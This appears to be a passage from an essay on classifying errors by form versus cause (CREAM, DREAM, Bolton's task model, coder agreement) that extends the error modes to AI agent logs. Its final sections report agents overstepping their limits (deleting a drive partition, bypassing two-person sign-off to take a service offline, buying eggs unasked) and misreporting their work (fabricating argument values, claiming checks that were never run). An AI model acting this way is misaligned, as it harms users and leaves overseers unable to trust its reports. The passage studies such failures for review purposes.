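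The "specific cognitive functions" are observation, interpretation, planning and execution, the four functions in Hollnagel's model of how people control their actions. Bedford and Bayley (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, count 13 types of failure under them: three in observation, three in interpretation, two in planning and five in execution. They also note that Hollnagel offered his classes as plausible, not definitive, and expected other fields to need other categories. DREAM, for example, keeps the division into person, technology and organisation but adds weather, the state of the road and obstructed views. Its driver genotypes include observation, interpretation and planning but not execution, probably because the phenotype already describes how the execution went wrong.

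CREAM also has nine "common performance conditions" that describe the overall setting, including the time available, the number of simultaneous goals, the time of day and the quality of collaboration in the crew. To predict errors with the basic version of the method, an analyst rates these conditions and derives a range for the probability of failure from the ratings alone. In the extended version, the analyst also picks the most likely of the 13 failure types for each step.

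Bedford and Bayley checked all 31,104 combinations of ratings to see whether the two versions agree. All 13 failure probabilities from the extended version fell within the basic version's range in fewer than 1% of the combinations. On average, about 70% of the 13 fell within it. By Hollnagel's own numbers, then, an analyst who knows the working conditions but not what kind of failure to expect can get the probability badly wrong. Those numbers are only plausible estimates, so the comparison tests the method's consistency and not its accuracy.

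### Links, networks and stop rules

To explain an accident, an investigator has to connect its causes as well as list them. CREAM and DREAM both connect causes using pairs of antecedents (causes) and consequents (effects). In DREAM, "permanent obstruction of view" can be an antecedent of "missed observation", which can be an antecedent of "misjudgement of situation", which can be an antecedent of the phenotype. Every genotype in the middle of the chain is the consequent of one link and the antecedent of the next.

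CREAM stores the possible links in a matrix with antecedents as columns and consequents as rows. To predict errors, an analyst starts with a column such as communication, finds the marked rows, looks up each of those consequents among the columns, and repeats this until no paths remain. An investigator of a past accident works back from the phenotype towards its causes.

The result is a network because Ljung Aust and colleagues regard thinking as a loop, in which people observe, interpret and revise their goals while other things are going on, rather than as a fixed series of stages. In DREAM's tables, for example, fatigue is a possible antecedent of a misjudged time gap, of a misjudged situation and, directly, of a phenotype. In a tree, where each item has one parent, fatigue would need a separate copy for each position. The tables also contain a few closed loops, in which a chain could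 return to its starting point. Ljung Aust and colleagues don't expect these to cause problems, because an investigator needs evidence from the accident for every genotype in the chain.

A network has no bottom level, so the investigator needs some other reason to stop. DREAM has three stop rules, which depend on a distinction between general genotypes, such as "attention allocation towards other than critical event", and specific ones, such as "daydreaming". The chain ends when:

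1. the likeliest cause is a specific genotype;
2. the tables list no antecedent for the last genotype chosen; or
3. the tables list antecedents, but none is relevant given the information about the accident.

The first two rules end the analysis when the scheme lists no further causes, and only the third depends on the evidence. An investigator could always go on to ask why the driver was daydreaming. Ljung Aust and colleagues acknowledge that any crash has infinitely many possible explanations, and they leave out very unlikely ones, such as a falling grand piano. They also advise against including factors that a project can't influence. A project with no influence on traffic law, for example, has no reason to ask whether a bad law contributed. DREAM began as an aid to developing driver assistance systems, and its genotypes reflect that purpose.

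### A crash at a T-junction

Ljung Aust and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a collision between two cars. A 38-year-old woman is driving home along a priority road at 45 to 50 km/h, where the limit is 50. About 200 metres from her house she reaches a T-junction, where a two-metre hedge blocks the view. A car pulls out of the side road, and she drives into its left side before she has time to brake or swerve.

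The phenotype is "timing: no action", because she did nothing to avoid the other car before it entered the junction. "Too high speed" was also available for this kind of crash, but she was not driving faster than anyone would expect. The investigators then work backwards:

| Consequent | Antecedent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: no action | Misjudgement of situation | She thought the junction was clear |
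| Misjudgement of situation | Missed observation | She said there was no other traffic |
| Missed observation | Permanent obstruction of view | The hedge |
| Permanent obstruction of view | Inadequate road design | The local authorities had asked the garden's owner to cut the hedge but had not enforced it |
| Misjudgement of situation | Attention allocation towards other than critical event | She said she was paying little attention to driving |
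| Attention allocation towards other than critical event | Daydreaming | She said she was wondering what her husband had made for dinner |
| Misjudgement of situation | Expectance of certain behaviours | She had priority, so she expected crossing traffic to give way |

One phenotype traces back to one misjudgement, which has three separate antecedents. The chains through road design and expectation end under the second stop rule because the tables list no antecedents for either. The chain through daydreaming ends under the first rule because daydreaming is a specific genotype.

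The quality of the evidence varies widely. Anyone can inspect the hedge. The daydreaming depends on the driver's own account, and is hard to reconcile with the accident description, which also says that she was "not tired or distracted". Her expectation that others would give way has the least support, because the investigators inferred it from the road layout rather than from anything she said. She did say that she knew the junction was difficult and had experienced several incidents there. The investigators cited this to reject another genotype, "incomplete judgement of situation", which applies only if the driver could not reasonably have predicted the event. It also makes it less likely that she trusted drivers on the side road to stop.

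Later in the manual, Ljung Aust and colleagues analyse the same crash from a less detailed description that doesn't mention dinner or the authorities' request. When they have less information, their explanation stops closer to the driver, with one chain ending at the hedge and another at her low attention. They justify stopping at the hedge by the second rule, but the fuller version shows that the tables contain an antecedent for the hedge, so the third rule would be the correct one.

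DREAM requires a separate chart for each road user, and the hedge also appears in the other driver's chart. She stopped at the give-way line, looked both ways, saw nothing and drove out. The phenotype is "too early action". Traced backwards, its causes are a misjudgement, a missed observation, the obstructed view and "inadequate information design". The last applies because the line was so far back that a driver who stopped behind it could not see cars coming from the left. The obstructed view is therefore traced to an unenforced request in one chart and a badly placed line in the other, and either could be corrected without changing anything about the two drivers.

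Ljung Aust and colleagues warn that a finished chart doesn't necessarily explain the accident, because it only sorts what the investigators know into categories. They write that "the job here is to classify, not speculate". For example, the procedure doesn't test whether the woman would have seen the other car in time if she had been concentrating. She might not have, because the hedge was in the way.

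### Bolton's attempt to join form and cause

DREAM classifies phenotypes and genotypes separately, whereas Bolton wanted a single classification that covers both. He starts from a task model, which divides a job into activities and activities into actions, and sets the conditions under which each may start, repeat or finish. An activity is always in one of three states: ready, executing or done. An erroneous action is a change of state that the conditions forbid, or the absence of a change that they require.

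Bolton's example is a machine that brews coffee from pods. Four conditions cover the main cases. The *start condition* is true when the task has reached the point where the activity should happen. The *precondition* is true when the machine's state requires the activity. The *completion condition* is true when the activity has achieved its goal, and the *end condition* is true when all its required parts are finished.

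| What the person does | What the person overlooks | Bolton's name |
|---|---|---|
| Refills the water while collecting a finished coffee | Start condition: refilling belongs to brewing | Activity capture intrusion |
| Tries to collect the coffee while the machine is still brewing | Precondition: brewing must be over | Activity premature intrusion |
| Prepares a machine that is already prepared | Completion condition: nothing is left to do | Activity completed intrusion |
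| Takes the mug but leaves the power on and the used pod inside | End condition: two parts remain | Activity post-completion omission |

Each name stands for a logical formula. The capture intrusion, for instance, is an activity that begins when

$$\neg\,\text{Start} \;\wedge\; \text{Precondition} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{Completion}$$

The low water level does call for a refill, but not at this point in the task. In GEMS terms, it has captured the person's attention. The formula therefore identifies the form of the erroneous action (an unplanned activity), where in the task it occurred, and the information the person did not take into account.

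Bolton combines the conditions systematically and arrives at 41 ways for an activity to go wrong and 11 for a single action. He then shows how to express each of Hollnagel's 1993 phenotypes and Reason's slips in the new terms. Some forms have several possible origins. For example, a premature start can occur because the person overlooked the start condition of an action, the start condition of the whole activity, or a time limit in a precondition. This is more specific than "inattention", so a designer can see which information people are missing. If they keep leaving the pod behind after taking the mug, the machine could hold the mug until they remove the pod.

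Bolton's comparison shows that the categories cover the older lists, but he doesn't classify any real incidents, so there is no evidence yet of how well analysts could use the categories.

Calling the result a cause is also a problem. An analyst can establish that the end condition was false by looking at the machine, without knowing anything about the person. To conclude that the person did not attend to the condition, the analyst has to assume that the person knew the task and was trying to do it correctly. Someone who leaves the used pod for a colleague to clear away gets the same label as someone who forgot it. Bolton acknowledges that his scheme doesn't identify why attention failed, for example because of a distraction, and that it can't identify a workaround as such, though it can classify the unexpected steps as intrusions.

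Bolton limits the scheme to slips for the same reason. He leaves out mistakes, in which the person doesn't know how to do the task properly, though he thinks some rule-based mistakes might fit if analysts could write the rules into the model. Suppose a hospital's task model includes adjusting the antibiotic dose for patients with kidney disease. An analyst who applied Bolton's categories to the junior doctor would conclude that the doctor had not attended to the patient's kidneys. But the doctor may have read the kidney results carefully and not known that they affected the dose.

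## Whether form can be recorded without judging cause

A pharmacist can see that the junior doctor prescribed the wrong dose of an antibiotic without knowing whether the doctor overlooked the kidney results or didn't know that they mattered. The case for recording form separately from cause builds on examples like this one, and has three premises:

1. An observer can read off a deviation by comparing what someone did with the plan.
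2. An investigator can only infer a cause.
3. If a record mixes the two, nobody can correct it when the inference changes.

Investigators should record the form first and the cause second, but they still need both. Busse (2002), in *Cognitive error analysis in accident and incident investigation in safety-critical domains*, points out that Hollnagel wanted a computer to recognise erroneous actions and alert the user, and that the phenotype (the observable form) is in principle enough for this. Hollnagel accepted that correcting or preventing errors also takes a theory of genotypes (the underlying causes).

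### Wheels and flaps

In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis joined the medical laboratory of the US Army Air Force, where he studied the controls of the B-17, a bomber with an unusually high number of crash landings. According to *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat together, pilots used them one after the other, and during busy landings they were retracting the landing gear instead of the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever. In 1947 Fitts and Jones showed that many other supposed pilot errors were also problems of cockpit design. Read and colleagues write that the errors virtually disappeared as a result of this work.

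Blaming the pilots had looked reasonable. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, investigators could show that a pilot had the data needed to identify the situation, and the pilot was the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently.

The explanation changed from the pilot's inattention to the cockpit's design, but the description of the act stayed the same. "The pilot retracted the landing gear instead of the flaps" is true under either explanation, and an analyst using CREAM would record an action on the wrong object. A file containing only the words "inattentive pilot" would have been misleading after 1942, and nobody could have corrected it because it left out what the pilot did.

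A file that recorded both the pilot's inattention and the retracted landing gear would have been easy to correct, however. The premise that nobody can correct a mixed record therefore holds only for records that keep the label and discard the observations behind it. Busse thinks this happens often. Analysts who use psychological error taxonomies may weigh several explanations before choosing a category, but they typically don't write down their reasoning, so later readers can't trace it.

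The errors stopped after Chapanis changed the B-17's levers, which is very strong evidence that the similar controls had caused them. But that evidence concerns B-17 landings in general, and an investigator of one particular crash would still have to infer that the pilot had confused the two controls rather than, for example, misheard an instruction.

Without an experiment of that kind, the choice of cause is partly a matter of convenience. Busse summarises an account by Rasmussen and colleagues of when people accept something as the fault behind an accident. The fault must explain the deviation, lie on the causal path that leads back from it, be familiar enough to seem reasonable, and have a known cure. The last two conditions depend on the investigators and their resources rather than on the accident. Noticing that the wheels went up does not depend on conditions like these.

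### Whose plan?

Observers can easily tell that the wheels went up by mistake because nobody wants to land without them. In other cases, they may not know what the person was trying to do. Busse notes that psychologists typically define human error as a deviation from the individual's own intention. By that definition, observers must judge what the person intended before they can identify an error, which is the kind of judgement that separating form from cause was supposed to postpone.

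With a written procedure or work order, an observer can record the form of an error without knowing what the person intended. If the work order tells a technician to close valve 1 and the technician closes valve 2, the action is on the wrong object. The observer doesn't need a theory of attention or memory to record this, but does need to know which task the technician was doing. If the technician had been called away to another job, closing valve 2 may have been what that job required.

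Read and colleagues trace the problem to the Latin roots of the words. "Error" comes from a word for wandering or going astray, and "accident" from one for falling. Both imply movement away from a correct path, and someone has to judge what that path is.

Hollnagel and Amalberti describe a field trial in air traffic control that shows how much this judgement can vary. Human factors specialists and air traffic controllers observed controllers at work and recorded errors using the same categories. The two groups agreed on only a small share of the errors. The human factors specialists tended to attribute errors to the controller's thinking, while the observers who were controllers tended to attribute them to working conditions and regarded some of the supposed errors as deliberate ways of managing the traffic.

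Suppose a controller leaves a pilot's call unanswered for ten seconds. An outside observer whose reference plan is "answer each call promptly" records a late action. A colleague who knows that the plan is to answer calls in order of urgency, and that the controller is dealing with a more urgent aircraft, records nothing. Their records differ because they compare the same delay with different plans. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of differing reference plans, since its observers were also choosing among kinds of error, but it does undermine the idea that any trained observer can identify deviations just by watching.

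Knowing the job does not ensure that coders agree either. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, Olsen gave 14 incident reports to a group of air traffic controllers and a group of human factors specialists. Both groups had worked through the same training workbook, and they coded the findings with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which largely sorts contributing causes. Consensus was similarly low in both groups. This fits the view that causes are hard to agree on, although Olsen suggests that HFACS itself and the way organisations report incidents may also be reasons for the low consensus.

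### Knowing how it ended

Woods and colleagues object more generally that knowing the outcome changes how people judge the process. They also hold that process and outcome are only loosely coupled, since good work can end badly and careless work can end well. If observers call an action an error because of what followed, the label reflects their hindsight as much as the action. In the parable about the man who typed the wrong number, someone in the crowd reminds the enlightened critics that they have the benefit of hindsight, and the critics have no answer.

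In the rupture disk job, the sequence A B C E D F means that the technician signs the work order before reopening the valve. If nothing happens, probably nobody will ever mention it, but if the vessel bursts in the minute between the signature and the reopening, it will be the first item in the report. The form is a reversal in both cases. Hindsight affects whether anyone looks for the reversal and whether they think it matters.

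Knowing the outcome can also affect the plan that investigators compare the actions with. After the burst, they may decide that the technician should have telephoned the control room before touching the valve, although no procedure required it. They then record an omission against a plan that did not exist when the technician was working. An observer can guard against both effects by using a plan written before the event and comparing every step with it, including the steps that did no harm. Neither precaution requires knowing why the technician signed early.

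This doesn't fully answer Woods and colleagues, who doubt that anyone who studies error can be a disinterested observer. They describe researchers as participants whose goals influence what they see. That must also apply to whoever writes the plan and decides how finely to divide it. For example, if the plan lists "replace the disk" as a single step, a reviewer can't use it to detect a reversal inside that step.

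### Seven coders and four accidents

If recording a form takes less inference than judging a cause, people who classify the same event should agree more often about its form than about its cause. Wallén Warner and Sandin (2010) tested agreement on both in *The intercoder agreement when using the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method*. Seven coders from different European countries analysed the same four accident scenarios with DREAM 3.0, an earlier version of the scheme that Ljung Aust and colleagues describe.

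| | Average agreement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Genotypes (causes) | 83% | 74–94% |
| Phenotypes (observable forms) | 78% | 57–100% |

Agreement was slightly higher on causes than on forms, the opposite of what the argument implies. The lowest agreement figure for forms was also well below the lowest for causes.

Before this test, Sandin (2008), in *Aggregating Case Studies of Vehicle Crashes by Means of Causation Charts*, had combined the DREAM charts from 26 intersection crashes to look for common patterns. Parts of the combined charts varied more than he expected, which he attributed to investigators compiling the original charts inconsistently. The revision that followed was DREAM 3.0. Sandin considered the agreement in the seven-coder test acceptable and expected better training to raise it.

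The five-point difference between the two averages is small. The phenotype average also rests on few choices, because there were only four accidents and each driver gets one chart with one phenotype. If there were eight drivers, the seven coders made 56 choices, and changing three of them could have closed the gap. The wide range for phenotypes is harder to dismiss, because the coders were far from unanimous on at least one choice.

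What 57% means depends on how one measures agreement. One measure is the share of coders who chose the most popular category. Another is the share of all possible pairs of coders who agree with each other. If $n_k$ of the seven coders choose category $k$, the two measures are

$$\frac{\max_k n_k}{7} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{7 \times 6}$$

They can give quite different results for the same choices:

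| How seven coders divide | Share choosing the most popular category | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 and 1 | 86% | 71% |
| 5 and 2 | 71% | 52% |
| 4 and 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 4, 1, 1 and 1 | 57% | 29% |

The reported minimum of 57% seems to be the share of coders who chose the most popular category, since it equals four out of seven. It could instead be the share of pairs of coders who agreed, averaged over two drivers, but no split of seven coders on a single driver gives 57% of pairs. If the first reading is right, the average of 78% means that between five and six of the seven coders typically chose the same form.

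Whether coders agree also depends on the level of detail. If one chooses "too late action" and another chooses "no action", they agree that the form was timing but disagree about the sub-type.

The main question in measuring agreement on causes is how to count the categories that neither coder chose. DREAM 3.2 has more than 50 general genotypes, and a chart uses only a few of them. Suppose two coders each choose four genotypes out of 50 and have two in common. If agreement includes the 44 genotypes that both left out, they agree on 46 of 50, or 92%. If it includes only the six that at least one of them chose, they agree on two of six, or 33%. A stricter test requires a complete match. Seacrist and colleagues report in *In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions* that raters agreed on all the contributing factors in only 24% of crashes. Agreement percentages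 for causes and forms are therefore hard to compare, even when they come from the same coders.

The design of DREAM also helps coders agree about causes. Its tables specify which genotypes can follow which, so two coders who have both chosen "missed observation" continue from the same list of possible antecedents. Version 3.0 was stricter than version 2.1, which had allowed indirect links. Coders can agree whether or not the links are right, because the tables leave them few alternatives. In *Dream 3.0. Documentation of references supporting the links in the classification scheme*, Wallén Warner, Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that the links were not based on published research when the scheme was built, and they review the literature to see how much support the links have.

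The way the scenarios were written may also have helped the coders agree. Ljung Aust and colleagues ask investigators to write an accident description that contains everything needed to confirm or dismiss each genotype. If the four scenarios followed this advice, someone had already interviewed the drivers, decided which statements mattered and written them down. A coder who reads that a driver was thinking about dinner needs to infer little to choose "daydreaming". Seven people who had each interviewed the driver themselves might have agreed much less.

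By contrast, the description may not settle which phenotype to record. The coder has to pick the moment when the driver lost control and then choose a single category for it, although timing, speed and distance can all describe the same collision. Drivers also have no list of steps that a coder could compare their actions with, so a coder who records that a driver braked too late needs a view on when the driver should have braked.

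The DREAM study is therefore weak evidence that causes are easier to judge than forms, but fairly good evidence that calling a category "observable" does not make people agree about it. It doesn't test how well observers agree when they compare a sequence of actions with a written plan, the situation Hollnagel's 1993 list assumes.

Later changes to DREAM fit this reading. Version 3.2 introduced "precipitating events", which classify what began the critical sequence from the vehicles' movements alone, such as an oncoming vehicle crossing the left line of the driver's lane. Ljung Aust and colleagues wanted these categories to be independent of who caused the conflict and of what the driver did or didn't do. A coder can therefore choose one without any idea of how the driver should have reacted. However, a precipitating event describes the traffic situation and leaves out the driver's action,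 which the phenotype is meant to describe.

### When the record ends before the action

Suppose the plan requires the technician to reopen the valve by 13:50, and the record stops at 14:00 with the valve still closed. The action is late if the technician is about to reopen the valve, but omitted if the technician has forgotten to.

The observer can record "not done by 14:00" without choosing between "too late" and "omitted". If the action was due at time $d$ and the record ends at time $T$, the record shows only that any delay is longer than $T-d$, here ten minutes. Statisticians call such an observation censored. "Too late" would add the claim that the action eventually happened, and "omitted" that it never did. Neither claim is about the person's mind, so the missing evidence concerns form, and the observer has no reason to guess at causes.

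To close the gap, the observer needs to know when the action could no longer serve its purpose. In the Houston accident, that was when the heat exchanger burst. Until then, even after the second operator had begun steaming the pipes, someone could have reopened the isolation valve and relieved the pressure.

In driving, the moment at which to choose the phenotype can sometimes be calculated from physics. For a rear-end crash, Ljung Aust and colleagues recommend that the coder choose it at the point when the driver no longer has the time or space to avoid the accident. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at rate $b$ needs $v^2/2b$ to stop. At 50 km/h, with hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 14 metres. A driver who first brakes 8 metres from a stationary car has braked too late, and one who hits it without braking has taken no action. If the recording stopped when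 each driver was 10 metres from the stationary car, the two would look the same, although it would already be too late for either to stop.

In the Alex Turner run, by contrast, the agent had not cloned the repository when the run ended after 22 minutes. It could no longer do so in that run, so "omission" is correct. If the log had broken off after ten minutes, a reviewer could have recorded at most "not yet done".

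### When the departure was sensible

Now suppose the technician has fitted the new disk and notices a crack in it. Reopening the valve would make the vessel leak, so the technician leaves it closed and immediately calls the control room to have the vessel shut down. The observed sequence is A B C F. Compared with the plan, the technician has skipped two steps and jumped forward to the telephone call.

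Departing from a plan because a disk is cracked is a deviation, but few people would call it erroneous. An erroneous action departs from what the plan or the situation required, and here they required different things. An observer who can't see the crack wouldn't know that they differed. One who can see it may write a new plan for a cracked disk and find no deviation.

Busse reports Rasmussen's view that people's variability lets them adapt and learn, and that human errors can be seen as "unsuccessful experiments with unacceptable consequences". The same departure from a procedure would then be an error in one case and a good adaptation in another, depending on whether it worked. Rasmussen also describes an "unkind" work environment as one where people can't correct the effects of an unsuitable variation before they become unacceptable. On this view, whether a departure counts as an error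 depends partly on whether the environment lets people correct its effects in time.

The comparison with the plan establishes deviations, but deciding which of them were erroneous takes a further judgement. This judgement is separate from an inference about causes, though the two are easy to confuse because both draw on the person's circumstances. The crack makes it right to leave the valve closed even if the technician never noticed the crack and forgot to open the valve.

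The record should therefore start with neutral entries such as "valve not reopened" and "control room called after step C", along with the plan the observer used. A reviewer can add "erroneous" later, with reasons. This is harder when the actors write and revise their own plans as they go, as many AI agents do.

### What depends on theory and what depends on the plan

The form of an error can stay the same when the explanation of its cause changes, but it depends on the plan. If the plan requires the technician to reopen the valve before signing the work order, doing these steps in the opposite order is a reversal. It remains a reversal if an investigator first attributes it to a distraction and then to a habit of doing the paperwork early, or abandons Reason's account of slips for Hollnagel's model of cognition. But if the plan allows either order, the same actions are not a reversal.

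The form does not depend on any theory of why people act as they do, but the vocabulary for describing it still involves some theory. Busse cites the psychologist Donald Norman's view that any categorisation of errors depends on a theory. The 1993 list presupposes that work consists of separate steps, and DREAM's phenotypes presuppose that driving means keeping within safety margins. An observer can state these assumptions about the work in advance.

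This supports recording form first, but the observer may already know the cause by then. Ljung Aust and colleagues tell investigators to go through all the material a few times before starting, so that they don't look for facts that suit an early theory. The advice is sound, but it means that investigators have usually read the driver's own explanation before they choose the phenotype. Recordings from ordinary driving allow a cleaner separation because they contain video and vehicle data but no interviews. Researchers could test whether interviews change the forms coders choose by giving some coders only the recordings and others the interviews as well.

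A procedure that puts "what" before "why" can still mix the two. Busse describes an accident investigation method developed at NASA that puts facts and a timeline under "when", behaviours and active failures under "what", and latent failures under "why". But it also puts root cause analysis under "what", so investigators who follow it start looking for causes before they finish describing what happened.

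## Whether the observable forms fit AI agents

CREAM grew out of nuclear power and train operation, where investigators have to reconstruct most actions from interviews, instruments and photographs. Someone reviewing an AI agent usually has a better record, because the harness logs each tool call with its arguments, time and result. But Hollnagel wrote the error modes for people who turn valves and press buttons, so some of the eight may not apply to an agent that sends requests to software.

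### Timing, duration, sequence and object

Suppose a finance team asks an agent to move last year's 1,200 invoices from the live database to an archive. The agent may start at 18:00, after the team has closed its books for the day. The plan has five steps:

- A: back up the live database
- B: copy the 1,200 invoices to the archive
- C: check that the archive holds all of them
- D: delete them from the live database
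- E: tell the finance team

Errors of *timing* are easy to find in a log that gives the time of every call. If the agent starts work at 17:40, it is too early. If the log contains no call for step A, the agent has omitted the backup, and CREAM classes omissions under timing too. An agent is less likely than a technician to start a step before the previous one has finished, because in the basic loop the model generates the next action only after the last result has arrived. This can still happen with background processes, for example if the agent counts the archived invoices while the copy is still running in the background.

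*Duration* comes up less often, because most calls last as long as the tool needs. The agent affects duration when it sets a time limit or decides how long to wait. If the backup needs four minutes and the agent allows it 30 seconds, the harness stops the command and leaves an incomplete file. The log still contains a call for step A, so a reviewer who only checks that each step is present will miss the problem.

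*Sequence* needs no adjustment either. Deleting the invoices before checking the archive is a reversal, just as signing the work order before reopening the valve was for the technician. Repetition takes more care. Ordinary software often attaches a unique key to each request so that the receiving system can discard duplicates. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model generates the request again on every attempt, so the second version may differ from the first and the key may not match. Two differently worded messages to the finance team about the same invoices are still a repetition, so a reviewer has to compare what the calls do as well as their text. A single call can also contain a whole script, so if the agent writes one that deletes the invoices and then tries to copy them, the reversal is within one log entry.

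An error of *object*, such as deleting the invoices from the archive instead of the live database, is often visible in the call, which names the table, file or account it acts on. But the same name can refer to different objects in different contexts. A command to delete the folder "invoices" removes the folder of that name in the agent's working directory, so the log can show the right name even when the agent deleted the wrong folder.

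### Direction, force, distance and speed

The remaining modes describe physical movement, and a reviewer has to give them a meaning in software first:

| Error mode | Meaning in a log of tool calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Source and destination swapped | The agent copies the archive over the live database |
| Force | Number of records or files that one call affects | The agent deletes 12,000 invoices instead of 1,200 |
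| Distance | How far a change spreads through folders or linked records | A deletion starts two folders too high and includes everything below |
| Speed | Rate of calls | The agent sends so many requests per second that the database refuses them |

Direction and speed apply to AI agents with little change. A copy operation has a direction because it has a source and a destination, and an agent's speed can be measured in calls per second. Servers have a standard code, 429, for refusing a client that sends too many requests.

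Force and distance are looser analogies. Deleting a million records can take the same short command as deleting one, and a folder structure has levels but no length. The two modes also overlap. Suppose every folder contains $f$ files and $b$ subfolders, except at the lowest level, where there are only files. A deletion that starts $h$ levels above the lowest level removes

$$N(h) = f\,(1 + b + \dots + b^h) = f\,\frac{b^{h+1}-1}{b-1}$$

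files. With 20 files and 10 subfolders per folder, the correct command removes 20 files, and one that starts two levels too high removes 2,220. One reviewer could record this as "too far" by two levels and another as "too much" by 2,200 files. A third could call it the wrong object, because the agent named the wrong folder.

The overtaking crash in DREAM had a similar overlap. But speeds and distances are related by fixed laws, while the relation between levels and files depends on how somebody had arranged the folders, which may be impossible to reconstruct after the deletion. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists a real case in which Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's cache but deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

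A reviewer can avoid most of these disputes by recording the quantities. The entry "Deleted 12,000 invoices, plan 1,200" shows the departure from the plan whether or not anyone calls it an error of force. This requires a plan that states the number and a log that includes the effect, but many commands report only that they finished.

### The opposite selection in DREAM

Some error modes depend on a plan, and others on physical movement. Omission, repetition, reversal and intrusion apply wherever work consists of separate actions in some order. Timing and duration also require a clock, and an agent's log usually has timestamps. The object mode requires only a plan that specifies what the action should affect. Force, distance, speed and direction presuppose that something is moving. The plan-based modes therefore fit an agent's log directly, while the physical ones fit only by analogy.

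Applying CREAM to road accidents raises the reverse of the problem with AI agents. DREAM, which adapts CREAM to road accidents, kept six of its eight modes but dropped sequence and duration, which depend most on separate, planned actions. Only timing and object transfer easily to both roads and agents.

DREAM also changed the modes it kept from CREAM. Distance in CREAM can be too short or too far, but DREAM has only "too short distance", which Ljung Aust and colleagues apply to the free road ahead of an overtaking car and to the sideways margin between two cars. CREAM's "wrong object" became "adjacent object", which would cover a driver who hits the accelerator instead of the brake. Ljung Aust and colleagues expect further changes, and say they will remove the precipitating events, which they added recently, if these hinder more than they help in practice.

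DREAM sets a precedent for dropping modes and redefining others when the domain changes. It gives weaker support for counting deleted records as force, because its redefined distance is still in metres and anyone can measure it. An agent reviewer who followed DREAM strictly would keep timing, duration, sequence and object, and replace the four physical modes with a single entry for a planned action with the wrong parameters, such as swapped arguments, too many records, too wide a reach or too high a rate.

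### Wrong content and false reports

Even with this change, the list has no place for some common errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarises ToolScan, a study that sorted language models' tool-call errors into seven types. Too few calls are omissions, and repeated calls are repetitions. An invented function name is roughly CREAM's "wrong action". Wrong argument names, wrong argument types and invalid formatting usually make the software reject the call, so the planned step stays undone.

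The seventh type, a wrong argument value, is harder to classify. A call with a wrong value may still be well formed, on time, in the right order and sent to the right tool. If the wrong value is a table name, the error is one of object, and if it is a number of records, the error can be classed as one of force. But agents also write prose and code as argument values, and CREAM has no mode for errors in these. For example, an agent might move the correct invoices and then tell the finance team that it moved those from the year before. The message is the planned action and goes to the planned recipient, but its content is wrong.

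Albayaydh and colleagues report that when a request lacks a required value, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking. A reviewer can often detect this without any theory about the model by searching the log for the value. A customer number that appears in no earlier message or tool result, for example, has no visible source. Wang and colleagues found calls whose arguments were still placeholders, such as a path named "path_to_local_copy", and the tools returned success anyway. They classed these calls, along with other made-up facts and results, as fabrication, and found that the error started there in 25 of their 95 failed runs. The count is provisional because an AI model annotated the runs and they have no figures for its agreement with human annotators.

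The second gap is false reports. If the agent never checks the archive but tells the finance team that it has, a reviewer using CREAM can record the missing check but not the false claim. Every error mode in CREAM comes from comparing an action with the plan, so none of them covers a claim that a reviewer finds by comparing the message with the log. In one run that Wang and colleagues annotated, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

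Calling such a message a lie is a judgement about its cause, so a reviewer can instead write that it "claimed a check that the log does not contain". The reviewer also has to confirm that the claim came from the model. In 25 of the 58 longer runs in a public collection, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues found these runs with a text search, so the count doesn't depend on the AI annotator.

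### Actions outside the authorised scope

An agent can also do something that it had no permission to do. "Intrusion" looks like the obvious label, since CREAM uses it for an action that the plan doesn't contain. But the plan and the permissions are different standards, and an action can meet one and not the other:

| | In the plan | Not in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | Copying the invoices | Reading the archive's documentation |
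| **Not authorised** | Deleting the invoices with an administrator's login that the agent found in a file | Changing another team's records |

Agents read many files that nobody listed in a plan. A reviewer who treated intrusion as a sign of overreach would flag all of these reads, but would pass the deletion with somebody else's login because deletion is step D. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an incident like the deletion. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A plan for fixing the bug might well have included changing the production system.

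The form "wrong object" doesn't identify out-of-scope actions either. It applies when an agent performs a planned action on the wrong target, whether or not it has permission to act on that target. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong one of its own two temporary files makes a wrong-object error within scope. The record therefore needs a separate yes-or-no entry for scope, next to the form, for every action.

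That entry is only as reliable as the written permissions. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs near him, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Presumably nothing he wrote prohibited buying eggs. Most people would still call the purchase unauthorised, but they would be relying on their own sense of what "find" means, as Xu and colleagues did when they decided that an agent should have gone on to contact Chen Xinyi.

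### Runs without a fixed plan

The fourth gap concerns the plan. Language models generate text with some randomness, so an agent may take different steps each time it runs the same task. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that different responses to the same query can be equally acceptable, and lists the definition of an acceptable trajectory as an open problem. Without that definition, a reviewer can't tell whether a missing step was wrongly skipped or wasn't needed in that run.

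A reviewer can often write down part of the order. In the invoice job, the copy has to happen before the check, and both the check and the backup have to happen before the deletion. The agent can make the backup first, between the copy and the check, or between the check and the deletion, and all three orders protect the invoices. A reviewer who insisted on A B C D E would find deviations in two of them. Checking only the necessary constraints avoids those false alarms and still catches a deletion that comes too early.

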